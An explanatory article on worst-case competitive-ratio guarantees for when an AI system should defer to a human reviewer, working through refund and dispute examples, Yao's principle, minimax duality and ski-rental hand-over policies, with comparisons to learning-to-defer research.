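# Worst-case guarantees for deciding when an AI system should defer to a human, and what Yao's principle says about their limits

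## What does a worst-case guarantee for deferring to a human promise?

A deferral policy is a rule that decides, case by case, whether an AI system acts alone or passes the decision to a human reviewer. For example, a shop's AI agent might settle a refund request itself or send it to a clerk. Acting alone has a cost, called the stake of the case, such as money lost on a false claim or a good customer turned away. Sending it to the clerk has a review cost, which covers the clerk's time and the customer's wait. The agent must choose before it knows what the next request will be, and often before it knows how much a mistake on the current one would cost. A worst-case guarantee is a mathematical limit on how badly a policy can do under those conditions, whatever requests arrive.

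Systems broadly like this are already in use. In August 2024 Alibaba ran a field experiment with 647 customer-service workers, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. An AI agent handled standardized chats under a worker's supervision, and the worker took over when monitoring software raised a flag or when the worker chose to step in. Workers maintained service quality when they took over because the agent had reached a technical limit, but did less well when the software called them in because the customer was already frustrated. The loss from calling in a human can therefore depend on when it happens, which the simplest models leave out.

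### The offline optimum and the competitive ratio

Some invented numbers make the refund case easier to work with. An ordinary request costs the shop $1 on average when the agent handles it alone, and a fraudulent one costs $25. A review costs $5, and the clerk always decides correctly. The agent cannot tell the two sorts of request apart. (If it could, and the clerk had unlimited time, there would be no problem to solve: it would send the clerk every request with a stake above $5.)

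Computer scientists call a problem like this "online", meaning that each decision is final and comes before the later inputs are known. The term does not refer to the internet, as Borodin and Pankratov (2019) explain in *Online Algorithms*, a draft textbook.

The guarantee compares a policy with a planner who knows the whole sequence in advance. That planner would leave every ordinary request to the agent, at $1, and send every fraudulent one to the clerk, at $5. The total is the offline optimum, the lowest possible cost for that sequence. A policy's competitive ratio is the largest value, over all possible sequences, of its expected cost divided by the offline optimum. A ratio of 2 means that the policy's expected cost is never more than double the offline optimum. *When to Match* (2026), a study of platforms that must choose when to pair up arriving participants, uses the same definition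 and proves a ratio of 2 for one policy on a class of balanced instances. When the aim is to collect benefits instead of avoiding costs, the ratio uses the optimum divided by the policy's expected benefit.

Letting the agent handle everything and having the clerk review everything both have a ratio of 5. The first policy costs $25 instead of $5 per request when all requests are fraudulent, and the second costs $5 instead of $1 when all are ordinary. No rule can do better without using randomness, because an opponent who knows the rule can work out every choice ahead of time. The opponent can then supply an ordinary request wherever the rule calls for a review and a fraudulent one wherever the agent acts alone, so that every request costs five times as much as it would under the better choice.

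If the agent flips a fair coin to decide whether to defer each request, an ordinary request costs $3 on average, against an optimum of $1, and a fraudulent one costs $15, against an optimum of $5. The expected cost is therefore three times the optimum on every sequence of requests. Yao's principle gives a lower bound on the worst-case ratio of any randomized policy, and here that bound is also 3, so no policy can guarantee a lower ratio.

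| Fraudulent requests in 100 | Offline optimum | Agent handles all | Clerk reviews all | Fair coin (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $500 | $300 |
| 2 | $108 | $148 | $500 | $324 |
| 50 | $300 | $1,300 | $500 | $900 |
| 100 | $500 | $2,500 | $500 | $1,500 |

The table also shows what the guarantee costs. The coin's expected cost is always the average of the two fixed policies' costs, so a shop that knew its share of fraud would pick the cheaper policy instead of flipping a coin. The coin protects a shop that doesn't know its share from the worst case, but on a day with two frauds in a hundred, it costs more than twice as much as the cheaper policy.

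Reviewing everything never costs more than $500, while flipping the coin can cost $1,500, so a shop that cares only about its largest possible bill should review everything. The competitive ratio is a different criterion because it also penalizes unnecessary reviews. Mathematics can't be used to settle whether to penalize them, because that depends on how scarce clerks are.

### Expected cost, and who picks the inputs

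The definition uses the policy's expected cost because the coin could land the wrong way on every request in a given day. If the definition counted that outcome, the ratio would be back at 5 and randomizing would not help. The expectation is over the policy's own coin flips, whose probabilities the designer knows exactly, so it requires no assumption about how often fraud occurs.

Over many requests, the flips average out. A hundred fraudulent requests cost a total of $1,500 on average, with a standard deviation of only $100. A single large decision has no such averaging, so its expected cost can be acceptable even when the outcome is bad half the time. *Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental* (2025) addresses this difficulty for a related problem.

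The calculation also assumes an oblivious adversary, who knows the policy and its probabilities but must fix all the inputs before any coin is flipped. Albers's survey *Online algorithms* (2003) gives the corresponding guarantee that, on every input sequence such an adversary can choose, the expected cost is at most *c* times the offline optimum, plus a constant. Borodin and Pankratov consider this the most natural opponent when the inputs do not react to the policy, as the weather does not react to a skier's purchases. Most refund customers do not react to the policy either. A fraud ring that probes the agent and adjusts its claims is closer to an adaptive adversary, who chooses later inputs after seeing what the policy has done so far.

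The added constant in Albers's version matters more than it looks. In symbols, the guarantee is

E[cost] ≤ *c* × (offline optimum) + *a*,

where *a* may not depend on the sequence. Borodin and Pankratov call a policy strictly competitive when it needs no such term. Suppose a policy for the shop had *c* = 3 and *a* = $1,000. Over a year in which the offline optimum came to $100,000, the extra $1,000 would hardly show. On the day with two frauds in a hundred, the same guarantee would allow a cost of $1,324, which is far more than the $500 that the clerk would charge for reviewing everything. An additive constant is harmless for long streams and can empty a guarantee of content for short ones.

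### How this differs from learning to defer

Most research on passing decisions from machines to people, called "learning to defer", instead fits a rule to past data to minimize the average loss on data of the same kind. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the loss counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the human expert's errors on the cases it passes on. The best possible rule then sends a case to the expert exactly when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's.

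A trained rule has a great advantage over the coin because it uses whatever the system can observe about each case. Real refund requests come with order histories and amounts, and the rule might catch most of the fraud with few reviews. But its performance is measured as an average, which holds for data like the training data. If the shop's records had no useful features and 2 percent fraud, the rule would let the agent handle everything. That is the right choice until the fraud share passes one in six, the point at which the two fixed policies cost the same.

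Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, measured what can happen when the data change. Their model predicts whether the water at a site on the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. They assign a loss of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. If the reviewer is perfect, the loss-based rule is to defer when the probability of an error times its loss exceeds the loss from a review. The rule therefore defers when the risk of error is above 1 percent for a day predicted to be safe, or above 33 percent for a day predicted to be too warm.

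On the home river, the model was right on 92.7 percent of test days. Chow's rule, an old and simple policy that defers when the model's confidence is low, had the lowest loss there, equivalent to 0.416 of a review per day. The researchers then applied the model and the policies to ten other river stations without refitting, and the model's error rate rose to between 33.6 and 82.8 percent. Chow's rule still sent only 8.2 to 35.6 percent of days to a reviewer, and it did not have the lowest loss at any of the ten stations. At eight of them, reviewing every day had the lowest loss. This is one task with a simulated reviewer who never errs and never runs out of time, so the numbers will not carry over to refunds. But the rule's design did not limit the loss once the river changed.

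The human can change too. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) fell from 82.74 percent in the early morning to 71.70 percent in the late morning. In an image-labelling experiment, they simulated an expert whose accuracy drops sharply partway through a session. A standard deferral rule reached 90.4 percent accuracy with this expert, and rules that allow for the drift reached about 93.8 percent. When the simulated expert followed the same curve in training and testing, most of the gain came from having learned that curve. These rules therefore improve average accuracy for a kind of change that the training data contain, which is valuable, but they give no bound on how far accuracy could fall under an unfamiliar change.

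A competitive ratio has the opposite strengths. It holds under any change in the inputs that the model allows, including a shift from no fraud to nothing but fraud overnight, but not if the model itself changes. For example, the figure of 3 no longer applies if the clerk starts making mistakes or if one fraud costs $250.

### Regret

Regret is the policy's loss minus the loss of a stated benchmark policy, whereas the competitive ratio is a quotient. Borodin and Pankratov describe regret as the machine-learning counterpart of the competitive ratio. The benchmark is usually weaker than the offline optimum. For example, it might be the single rule that would have done best in hindsight if applied to every case.

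A policy can do well on regret and badly on the ratio, or the reverse. If one of six refund requests is fraudulent, letting the agent handle all six costs $30, and so does having the clerk review all six. A policy that costs $30 therefore has no regret against the better fixed policy, yet it costs three times the offline optimum of $10. The fair coin has the best possible ratio, but when two in every hundred requests are fraudulent, it costs $176 more per hundred than letting the agent handle everything, and the total loss keeps growing as more requests arrive.

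### Forms of the problem

So far, the refund requests have been separate cases, and the agent's only obstacle has been that it cannot see the stake. Other obstacles lead to different problems, with quite different known bounds.

An agent may be in the middle of one long task, such as a dispute that drags on for days, with costs mounting at every step. It must decide when to hand the task over to a person permanently. This decision has the same structure as the ski-rental problem, in which a skier who does not know how long the season will last must choose each day between renting and buying. Randomized policies for ski rental approach a ratio of e/(e − 1), about 1.58. If the shop has several levels of review, from an automated check up to a fraud specialist, the corresponding rental problem has several options instead of two. For that problem, *Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental*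 cites optimal randomized ratios of e/(e − 1) or e, about 2.72, depending on how the costs of moving between levels add up.

Clerks may have time for only twenty reviews a day, so the agent must ration them without knowing whether a worse case will arrive after the last one is gone. Here it is natural to count the harm that each review prevents as a benefit. The closest theory is online resource allocation. *Modern Primal-Dual Frameworks for Prior-Free Online Resource Allocation* (2026) sets up the basic model, in which an adversary selects both the instance and the order of arrival. Guarantees are harder to get than for hand-overs. According to *Single-Sample and Robust Online Resource Allocation* (2025), a bounded ratio is generally impossible when arrivals are adversarial, unless one adds assumptions such as a limit on how much any single request can be worth.

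The shop may also not know how reliable its agent is, and may find out only by paying for reviews. Or a mistake may do irreversible harm, so large that no later saving makes up for it. The refund example suggests how larger losses change the best policy. If the worst fraud costs $985 instead of $25, the fair coin lets the agent act alone far too often. The best randomized policy lets it act alone on only 2 percent of requests, and its ratio is 4.92, barely better than reviewing everything.

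### What researchers have proved about deferral itself

The refund figures come from a worked example that readers can check by hand. The ratios for hand-overs and levels of review come from published theorems about rental problems. Applying them to human review requires arguing that letting the agent continue is like renting and that calling in a person is like buying.

Theorems specifically about online deferral mostly bound regret, and they mostly assume some randomness in the inputs. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can send questions to a queue of human experts. Wrong answers, reviews and time spent in the queue all add to the loss, much as in the refund case. The paper assumes that each answer's confidence and correctness are drawn together from one fixed distribution, independently of other answers. The benchmark is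 the best policy for someone who already knows how accurate the model is at each level of confidence and faces the same queue. The result bounds the extra loss from having to learn those accuracies, and it would not cover a sudden wave of fraud.

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, come nearer to the worst case. They let an adversary choose the cases and the available experts in advance, while the correct answers still come from a fixed probability rule. They defend this compromise by arguing that an expert's reliability means little without a consistent source of truth to measure it against. That is a fair point about learning whom to trust, but competitive analysis avoids the issue by letting the adversary set the costs directly. In exchange, the algorithm faces a harsher comparison.

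Published competitive ratios for human review appear to be scarce, and there may be none. The nearest result is for a system that can try a problem on several language models of different price and ability, without knowing how hard the problem is. Bu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *OR for AI That Does OR*, compute a schedule of attempts whose expected loss stays within a constant factor of a benchmark. The benchmark is given the problem's difficulty but not whether each attempt will succeed, so it is weaker than a true offline optimum. The constant depends on each model's chance of success, which they take as given. For a human reviewer, someone would first have to measure that chance, and the radiologists' figures suggest that it might change within a morning.

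## How does Yao's principle limit every randomized policy?

In the refund example, a fair coin guarantees a competitive ratio of 3, and no other policy can guarantee a lower one. Checking the second claim directly would mean examining every way of randomizing, including policies that adjust their probabilities after each request. Yao's principle avoids that search by replacing the question of how randomized policies perform on their worst input with the easier question of how deterministic policies (which never flip coins) perform on a random input.

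For any probability distribution over inputs, consider the lowest expected cost that a deterministic policy can achieve. By Yao's principle, every randomized policy has an expected cost at least that high on its own worst input.

Andrew Yao introduced the principle in *Probabilistic Computations* (1977). Kesselheim (2020), in *Yao's Principle*, notes that it also covers algorithms that are not online. It applies directly to deferral policies, without our having to show that reviewing a case resembles some other problem. The deferral game that follows is a worked example, not a published result about human review.

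### A game between a policy and an input

An AI system faces one case without knowing whether the stake is *m* = $1 or *M* = $1,000. Review costs *c* = $10 and the reviewer is always right, so the offline optimum is $1 for the low stake and $10 for the high one. Dividing each policy's cost by that optimum gives four ratios.

| | Stake is $1 | Stake is $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defer | 10 | 1 |
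| Never defer | 1 | 100 |

Always deferring therefore has a competitive ratio of 10, and never deferring has a ratio of 100.

This table defines a zero-sum game. The designer picks a row, an opponent picks a column, and the number where they meet is the designer's loss and the opponent's gain. A randomized policy is a random choice of row.

Borodin and Pankratov explain why that description covers even very complicated randomized policies. If we fix all the policy's coin flips before the first case arrives, its decisions depend only on the inputs, so the policy becomes deterministic. Running a randomized policy is therefore the same as drawing a deterministic policy at random and following it. With a single case, there are only two deterministic policies to draw from, so one number, the probability *q* of deferring, describes any mixture of them.

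If the stake is $1, the expected ratio is 10*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 9*q*. If the stake is $1,000, it is *q* + 100(1 − *q*) = 100 − 99*q*. Raising *q* increases the first ratio and lowers the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. That happens at *q* = 11/12, where both ratios are 9.25.

This is only slightly better than the ratio of 10 from always deferring. The coin saves an average of 75 cents on a $1 case but raises the expected cost of a $1,000 case from $10 to $92.50. The ratio still improves because it divides each cost by what the planner would have paid.

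### Why no policy can beat 9.25

The opponent can also randomize, choosing the $1,000 stake with probability 1/12. Always deferring then has a ratio of 10 with probability 11/12 and 1 with probability 1/12, which averages 9.25. Never deferring has a ratio of 1 with probability 11/12 and 100 with probability 1/12, which also averages 9.25. Every mixture of the two policies therefore averages 9.25 too. A policy with an expected ratio below 9.25 on both stakes would average less than 9.25, so no such policy exists.

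The general proof takes three steps. Write *c*(*a*, *x*) for the cost of deterministic policy *a* on input *x*, let *A* be a policy drawn at random, and let *X* be an input drawn at random. Then

max over *x* of E[*c*(*A*, *x*)] ≥ E[*c*(*A*, *X*)] ≥ min over *a* of E[*c*(*a*, *X*)].

The first inequality holds because a maximum is never smaller than an average. The middle term averages over both policies and inputs, and the order of averaging doesn't change the result. Averaging over the inputs first gives one expected cost for each deterministic policy, and the second inequality holds because the average of these costs is never smaller than their minimum. The "cost" can be money or, as in the table, a ratio.

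*Randomization can be as helpful as a glimpse of the future* (Mikkelsen, 2015) points out that this argument does not need any game theory. It still works with infinitely many policies and inputs, provided that costs are never negative. The University of Waterloo course notes *Minimax Principle* call this the "easy (or even perhaps trivial)" direction and reserve Yao's name for the stronger statement that the two ends of the chain are equal.

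The proof assumes that the policy and the input are drawn independently, which is true for an oblivious adversary but may not be for an adaptive one.

### A limit is not a guarantee

The principle does not guarantee that some policy achieves the bound, or that preparing for the hard distribution (a distribution over inputs on which every deterministic policy does badly) will produce one. In the example, never deferring is a best possible response to the hard distribution, with an average ratio of 9.25, but its worst-case ratio is 100. A designer who tuned a policy to that distribution could end up with one that never defers.

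The guarantee of 9.25 came from specifying a particular coin and computing its ratio on each stake, not from Yao's principle. The principle then showed that no policy can have a better guarantee, and both steps are needed to call a policy optimal.

A badly chosen distribution also gives a true but weak bound. If the opponent picks each stake half the time, always deferring averages 5.5 and never deferring averages 50.5. The principle then implies that no policy can guarantee less than 5.5, but it would be a mistake to look for a policy that achieves 5.5.

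On harder problems, there is often a gap between the ratio a policy is proven to achieve and the lower bound. In paging, for example, a computer's fast memory has room for *k* pages, and the goal is to minimize how often the computer needs a page that is not there. Borodin and Pankratov use random requests to prove that no randomized algorithm has a ratio below 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*. They also show that an algorithm called Mark has a ratio of at most twice that. With room for ten pages, the lower bound is about 2.93 and Mark's guarantee is about 5.86.

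Liu, Khuller and Tang (2026), in *Online Span Minimization for Flexible Uniform Jobs*, leave a narrower gap between the ratio they achieve and the lower bound they prove. They schedule jobs of equal length so that a machine is on for as little time as possible. Their randomized algorithm has a ratio of about 1.443, and they prove that no algorithm can get below about 1.366.

### The general formula

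The single-case game has a tidy general solution. Let *a* = *c*/*m*, the factor by which an unnecessary review overspends, and let *b* = *M*/*c*, the factor by which a missed review does. Both are greater than 1. The best policy defers with probability (*b* − 1)/(*a* + *b* − 2), and its ratio is

1 + (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1)/(*a* + *b* − 2).

In the refund example, *a* and *b* were both 5, which gives a ratio of 3. If the worst fraud is $985, *b* becomes 197 and the ratio rises to 4.92.

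Randomizing helps most when the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad. If *a* = *b*, the best ratio is (*a* + 1)/2, roughly half the ratio of either fixed policy. If one factor is much larger than the other, the best policy nearly always avoids the worse mistake, and its ratio is close to the smaller factor.

The formula also covers cases whose stake can be any amount between *m* and *M*, because the opponent gains nothing from using the amounts in between. For stakes below the review cost, the policy's ratio is highest at the smallest stake, where the same $10 review cost is divided by the smallest optimum. For stakes above the review cost, the optimum stays at $10 while the expected loss grows with the stake, so the ratio is highest at the largest stake.

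The low stake *m* has a surprisingly large effect. In the following figures, the review cost stays at $10 and the high stake at $1,000.

| Low stake | Best possible ratio | Probability of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1.99 | 99% |
| $1 | 9.25 | 92% |
| $0.10 | 50.5 | 50% |
| $0.01 | 91.1 | 9% |
| approaching 0 | approaches 100 | approaches 0 |

As *m* falls to 0, the best policy approaches one that never asks for a review, and its ratio rises to that policy's ratio, *M*/*c*. This is strange advice, because the money at stake barely changes when the harmless case costs one cent instead of one dollar. Yet the recommended share of reviews drops from 92 percent to 9 percent, and the expected cost of a $1,000 case rises to about $911. This happens because a $10 review of a one-cent case costs a thousand times the optimum, which is a worse ratio than losing $1,000 when a review would have cost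 $10.

Regret does not have this problem. A designer minimizing the largest expected regret, measured in dollars against the offline optimum, would defer about 99 percent of the time whether the low stake was a dollar or a cent. The single-case ratio is therefore a poor objective for a system whose routine cases cost almost nothing when they go unreviewed, even though the theorem about it is correct.

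### When the bound is exact

In the single-case game, the best coin and the hardest distribution give the same expected ratio. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees this for every finite game, meaning one with finitely many deterministic policies and finitely many inputs. Each player's problem can be written as a linear program. The designer chooses probabilities for the policies to minimize the largest expected ratio on any input, and the opponent chooses probabilities for the inputs to maximize the smallest expected ratio of any policy. These two programs are duals, so they have the same optimal value by the duality theorem of linear programming.

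In a finite game, a perfect hard distribution always exists, but it can be hard to find. Suppose the system handles ten cases in a row, each with one of two stakes, and learns the stake after each decision. A deterministic policy must specify whether to defer after every possible history, so there are 2¹⁰²³ such policies. No computer could list them all, so people usually have to find the distribution by reasoning about the problem.

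Mikkelsen observes that online problems are almost always infinite games, because nothing limits the length of the input. In such games the easy direction of Yao's principle still holds, but equality may not. Suppose a shop must book a number of clerk-hours in advance, at no charge for unused hours. It pays $1 if it has booked enough and $2 if it hasn't, and the optimum is always $1. Whatever random rule the shop uses, an opponent can name a workload so large that the booking almost certainly falls short, so no policy can guarantee a ratio below 2. But if the opponent must first commit to a distribution of workloads, the shop can book enough hours to cover nearly all of it, and its expected ratio is close to 1. The best lower bound obtainable from Yao's principle is therefore 1, although the best ratio any policy can guarantee is 2.

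The shop in that example has infinitely many possible bookings. Borodin and Pankratov note that the existence of a perfect hard distribution depends on the set of possible answers being finite. That is encouraging for deferral, where each decision has only two answers. Mikkelsen identifies a class of "compact" online problems, for which distributions over finitely many inputs come arbitrarily close to the best possible bound. The class includes paging and any problem that fits a standard model called a metrical task system, with finitely many states and tasks. A deferral problem would need its own argument to show that it belongs. According to the University of Waterloo notes, equality can also fail for some ways of measuring a randomized algorithm's cost and errors.

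None of this matters when we already have a policy whose guarantee equals the lower bound from some distribution. The game with every stake from $1 to $1,000 has infinitely many inputs, but the coin guarantees 9.25 and the distribution on the two extreme stakes rules out anything lower, so 9.25 is the best possible guarantee.

### Two ways to average a ratio

The hard distribution used so far puts probability 1/12 on the $1,000 stake. A second distribution proves the same bound but puts only 1/111 there. The two distributions correspond to different ways of averaging, which are easy to confuse.

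The proof above computes the ratio on each input and averages the ratios, which gives the expectation of ratios. One can instead divide the policy's average cost by the average offline optimum, which gives the ratio of expectations. Hartline and Johnsen (2023) prove in *Extension of Minimax for Algorithmic Lower Bounds* that both forms give valid lower bounds.

The second form follows from averaging. Suppose a randomized policy's expected cost is at most *C* times the optimum on every input. Then its average cost over any distribution of inputs is at most *C* times the average optimum. The best deterministic policy for that distribution has an average cost no higher than the randomized policy's, so *C* is at least the deterministic policy's ratio of expectations.

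When the $1,000 stake has probability 1/111, deferring costs $10, and so does acting alone on average. The optimum costs $120/111 on average, or about $1.08. Dividing $10 by this gives 9.25 again.

Each distribution gives a tight bound only for its own form. All four bounds in this table are true, but two are much weaker than they could be.

| Probability of the $1,000 stake | Bound from the expectation of ratios | Bound from the ratio of expectations |
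|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 9.25 | 5.71 |
| 1/111 | 1.89 | 9.25 |

To get from the first distribution to the second, divide each input's probability by its offline optimum and rescale so that the results add up to 1. The $1 stake has probability 11/12 and optimum 1, which leaves 110/120. The $1,000 stake has probability 1/12 and optimum 10, which leaves 1/120. Rescaling turns these into 110/111 and 1/111. In symbols, if *p*(*x*) is the old probability and OPT(*x*) the optimum, the new probability is

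*p*′(*x*) = [*p*(*x*)/OPT(*x*)] / Σ [*p*(*y*)/OPT(*y*)],

where the sum runs over all inputs *y*. Under *p*′, the ratio of expectations equals the expectation of ratios under *p* for every policy, as long as the optimum is never zero. The division by the optimum has simply moved from the costs into the probabilities.

The second distribution, unlike the first, has a practical meaning. Its share of high stakes, (*c* − *m*)/(*M* − *m*), is the share at which reviewing everything costs the same as reviewing nothing. For the refund shop, it was one in six. At that share, a shop has no good reason to prefer either fixed policy, but a planner who could see the stakes would save a lot.

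The two distributions can also differ greatly. If the low stake is one cent, the distribution for the expectation of ratios has high stakes 91 percent of the time, while the one for the ratio of expectations has them about 1 percent of the time. The 91 percent is a weighting that suits one way of averaging, not a description of a dangerous environment.

Researchers choose whichever form makes the algebra easier. Hartline and Johnsen recommend the ratio of expectations because the two expectations can be calculated separately, and Kesselheim uses it for ski rental. *On the Cyclic Assumption of the Cow-Path Search Algorithm* (2026), which studies how to search several paths for a goal at an unknown distance, uses the expectation of ratios instead. The distance *x* has probability density *εx*^−(1+*ε*) for *x* ≥ 1. When *ε* is 1 or less, the expected distance is infinite, so the ratio of expectations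 has no meaning, but the expectation of ratios can still be finite.

The argument needs more care with benefits. Suppose a clerk can review only one of two requests. One review would prevent $100 of harm and the other $1, and the system cannot tell which is which. A fair coin prevents $50.50 on average, so the ratio of the best possible benefit to its expected benefit is 100/50.5, or about 1.98. If each request is equally likely to be the $100 one, any deterministic choice has a ratio of 1 or 100 with equal probability, which averages 50.5. Applying the expectation-of-ratios argument unchanged would wrongly imply that no policy can have a ratio below 50.5, even though the coin's is about 1.98.

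The error comes from averaging a ratio with the policy's benefit in the denominator, because the average of a reciprocal is not the reciprocal of the average. The ratio of expectations gives the correct bound of 1.98. Alternatively, one can average the policy's benefit divided by the optimum, then invert the result.

### From one case to a stream

A deferral policy normally handles many cases, but past stakes don't help it predict the next one if the opponent draws each stake independently from the hard distribution, with a 1/111 chance of $1,000. Deferring costs $10 and acting alone costs $10 on average, so any policy's expected total over *n* cases is $10*n*, even if it learns every stake immediately after deciding. The optimum averages $1.08 per case, so the bound stays at 9.25 however many cases there are.

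A policy that flips a biased coin to defer each case with probability 11/12 has an expected cost of at most 9.25 times the optimum on every case. Because costs add across cases, the same bound holds for the total. If only expected cost mattered, the system could flip once at the start and then defer every case or none. Separate flips are still better because they make the total cost far less variable and avoid revealing the whole plan to an adaptive adversary after the first decision.

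Allowing an additive constant of $1,000 would make the bound trivial on a stream of 100 cases, but on 100,000 cases it would lower the bound only to 9.24.

*Time-Optimal k-Server* (Frei, Komm and colleagues, 2025) states a version of Yao's principle that allows for an additive constant. This version requires a series of distributions over longer and longer inputs, all with the same lower bound on the ratio of expectations, and an expected optimum that grows without limit. No randomized algorithm can then achieve a ratio below that bound. For the strict ratio, which allows no additive constant, a single distribution over finitely many inputs is enough.

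### Finding a hard distribution

For ski rental, Kesselheim looks for a distribution on which every deterministic rule has the same expected cost. For a single case, setting the share of high stakes at the break-even point meets this condition. For a running task, the same condition determines how likely the task must be to continue at each step. When reviews are limited, the opponent has to keep the system from predicting whether a worse case is still to come.

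Equal costs are a guide, but only the policies that the best randomized policy chooses among need to tie on the hardest distribution. A poor policy can do worse than the rest without weakening the bound.

For a broad family of problems related to ski rental, Steven Seiden has developed a method for deriving an optimally hard distribution from a few parameters of the problem. The method is useful for hand-over decisions that fit the family. For decisions with a more unusual cost structure, a designer may have to guess a distribution, compute the bound, and check how close the best known policy comes to it.

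## When should an AI hand over a running task?

Some of a shop's work runs over many exchanges instead of arriving as separate refund requests. Suppose the shop's AI agent is handling a customer's dispute over a lost parcel. Each exchange of messages the agent handles alone costs the shop $1 on average, in mistakes and lost goodwill. A clerk who takes over must first read the whole thread, which costs $4, but can then finish the dispute at no further cost. Nobody knows how many exchanges the dispute will take, so the shop could waste money by calling the clerk just before the dispute would have ended, or by not calling the clerk at the start of one that drags on for weeks.

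In general, each unsupervised step costs 1 and a hand-over costs *B*, once. The only decision is how long to wait before handing over. This is the ski-rental problem again: an unsupervised step is like renting skis for a day at $1, and the hand-over is like buying them for *B*, after which skiing is free. *Ski-Rental*, a textbook chapter by Vaze (2024), describes an equivalent problem closer to human review, in which a customer waiting for a cheap shared server can switch at any time to an expensive dedicated one.

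Carrying the published ski-rental ratios over to human review assumes the following:

- Every unsupervised step costs the same, and the policy sees the cost as it arises.
- The policy knows *B* in advance, and *B* stays fixed.
- The hand-over is permanent and removes all later cost.
- The task's length does not depend on the policy's coin flips, so the adversary is oblivious.

### Waiting until the costs match

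A planner who knew that the task would last *x* steps would incur a cost of *x* or *B*, whichever is smaller. The planner would leave the dispute to the agent if it would last four exchanges or fewer, and otherwise call the clerk at the start. The table shows how the cost of each fixed waiting time compares with the planner's.

| Policy | 1 exchange | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
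| Offline optimum | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $4 | |
| Hand over at once | $4 | $4 | $4 | $4 | $4 | 4 |
| After 1 exchange | $1 | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 | 2.5 |
| After 2 | $1 | $2 | $6 | $6 | $6 | 2 |
| After 3 | $1 | $2 | $3 | $7 | $7 | 1.75 |
| After 4 | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $8 | 2 |

The best fixed rule is to hand over in place of the step that would bring the accumulated cost to *B*. If the task ends before then, the policy's total cost equals the optimum. Otherwise, its total cost is *B* − 1 for the unsupervised steps plus *B* for the hand-over, while the optimum is *B*. The worst-case ratio is therefore (2*B* − 1)/*B*, or 2 − 1/*B*.

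Kesselheim (2020) proves in *Ski Rental* that no deterministic policy can guarantee a ratio below 2 − 1/*B*. Suppose a policy hands over after *a* steps. An opponent who knows this can make the task last *a* + 1 steps, so that the hand-over saves only one step. The policy's loss is then *a* + *B*, and the optimum is the smaller of *a* + 1 and *B*. If *a* is less than *B*, the ratio is at least 1 + (*B* − 1)/(*a* + 1), which is smallest when *a* = *B* − 1 and then equals 2 − 1/*B*. If *a* is *B* or more, the ratio is at least 2. A policy that never hands over has no finite ratio, because the task can go on forever.

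When each step's cost is small compared with *B*, the ratio approaches 2 and the rule amounts to handing over once the agent has cost as much as the hand-over would.

### Choosing the moment at random

The opponent can exploit the fixed rule only because the moment of hand-over is predictable. Choosing that moment with even one coin flip improves the guarantee. Kesselheim analyses a policy that hands over when the cost reaches either three quarters of *B* or all of *B*, with equal probability, and finds a ratio of at most 1.875.

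The best policy spreads its choice over every step up to the break-even point. *The Transactional Conflict Problem* (2018) gives the formula, in which the chance of handing over just before step *i* is

*p*(*i*) = (1 − 1/*B*)^(*B* − *i*) / (*B*[1 − (1 − 1/*B*)^*B*]), for *i* = 1, …, *B*.

For the dispute, with *B* = 4, the four chances are 27/175, 36/175, 48/175 and 64/175, or about 15, 21, 27 and 37 percent. A one-exchange dispute has an expected cost of (27 × 4 + 148 × 1)/175 dollars, which is 256/175, or about $1.46. For two exchanges, the expected cost is (27 × 4 + 36 × 5 + 112 × 2)/175, exactly twice as much. The third and fourth exchanges each add the same amount, and after that neither the expected cost nor the optimum rises. The ratio of expected cost to the optimum is therefore about 1.463 for every length. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Algorithms via Input Subsampling* (2026) calls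 a policy with this property an equalizer.

The random policy does cost the shop more on short disputes. It adds 46 percent to the expected cost of every dispute, while the fixed rule adds nothing to disputes of up to three exchanges. If the short disputes last one exchange, the random policy is cheaper on average only when more than about 29 percent of disputes reach a fourth exchange.

With many small steps, the probabilities approach a smooth curve. If we measure task lengths and hand-over times in units of *B*, the break-even point is at 1. *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023) states that the best density for the hand-over time *x* is then e^*x*/(e − 1) between 0 and 1. The density rises with *x*, and the average hand-over time is 0.58.

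Checking the ratio takes one integral. If the task's length *t* is at most 1, the policy pays *x* + 1 when it hands over at some *x* before *t*, and *t* when it has not handed over by the end. Its expected cost is

∫₀ᵗ (*x* + 1) e^*x*/(e − 1) d*x* + *t* ∫ₜ¹ e^*x*/(e − 1) d*x* = [*t*e^*t* + *t*(e − e^*t*)]/(e − 1) = *t* × e/(e − 1).

The optimum is *t*, so the ratio is e/(e − 1), about 1.582. If the task is longer than 1, the policy has certainly handed over by time 1, so its expected cost stays at e/(e − 1) and the optimum stays at 1.

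The exponential curve comes from balancing the policy's spending against the planner's. Lotker, Patt-Shamir and Rawitz (2008), in *Rent, Lease or Buy*, look for a policy whose expected spending always runs at a fixed multiple *c* of the optimum's. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the policy has handed over by time *x*. At that moment its expected spending has two parts: 1 − *F*(*x*) for running costs, because the agent may still be working, and *F*′(*x*) for hand-overs taking place right then. Before the break-even point the optimum grows at rate 1, so

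*F*′(*x*) + 1 − *F*(*x*) = *c*.

With *F*(0) = 0, the solution is *F*(*x*) = (*c* − 1)(e^*x* − 1). The optimum stops growing after the break-even point, *x* = 1, so any chance that the agent is still running after that would push the policy's expected cost above *c* times the optimum. Hand-over must therefore be certain by *x* = 1, and setting *F*(1) = 1 gives *c* = e/(e − 1).

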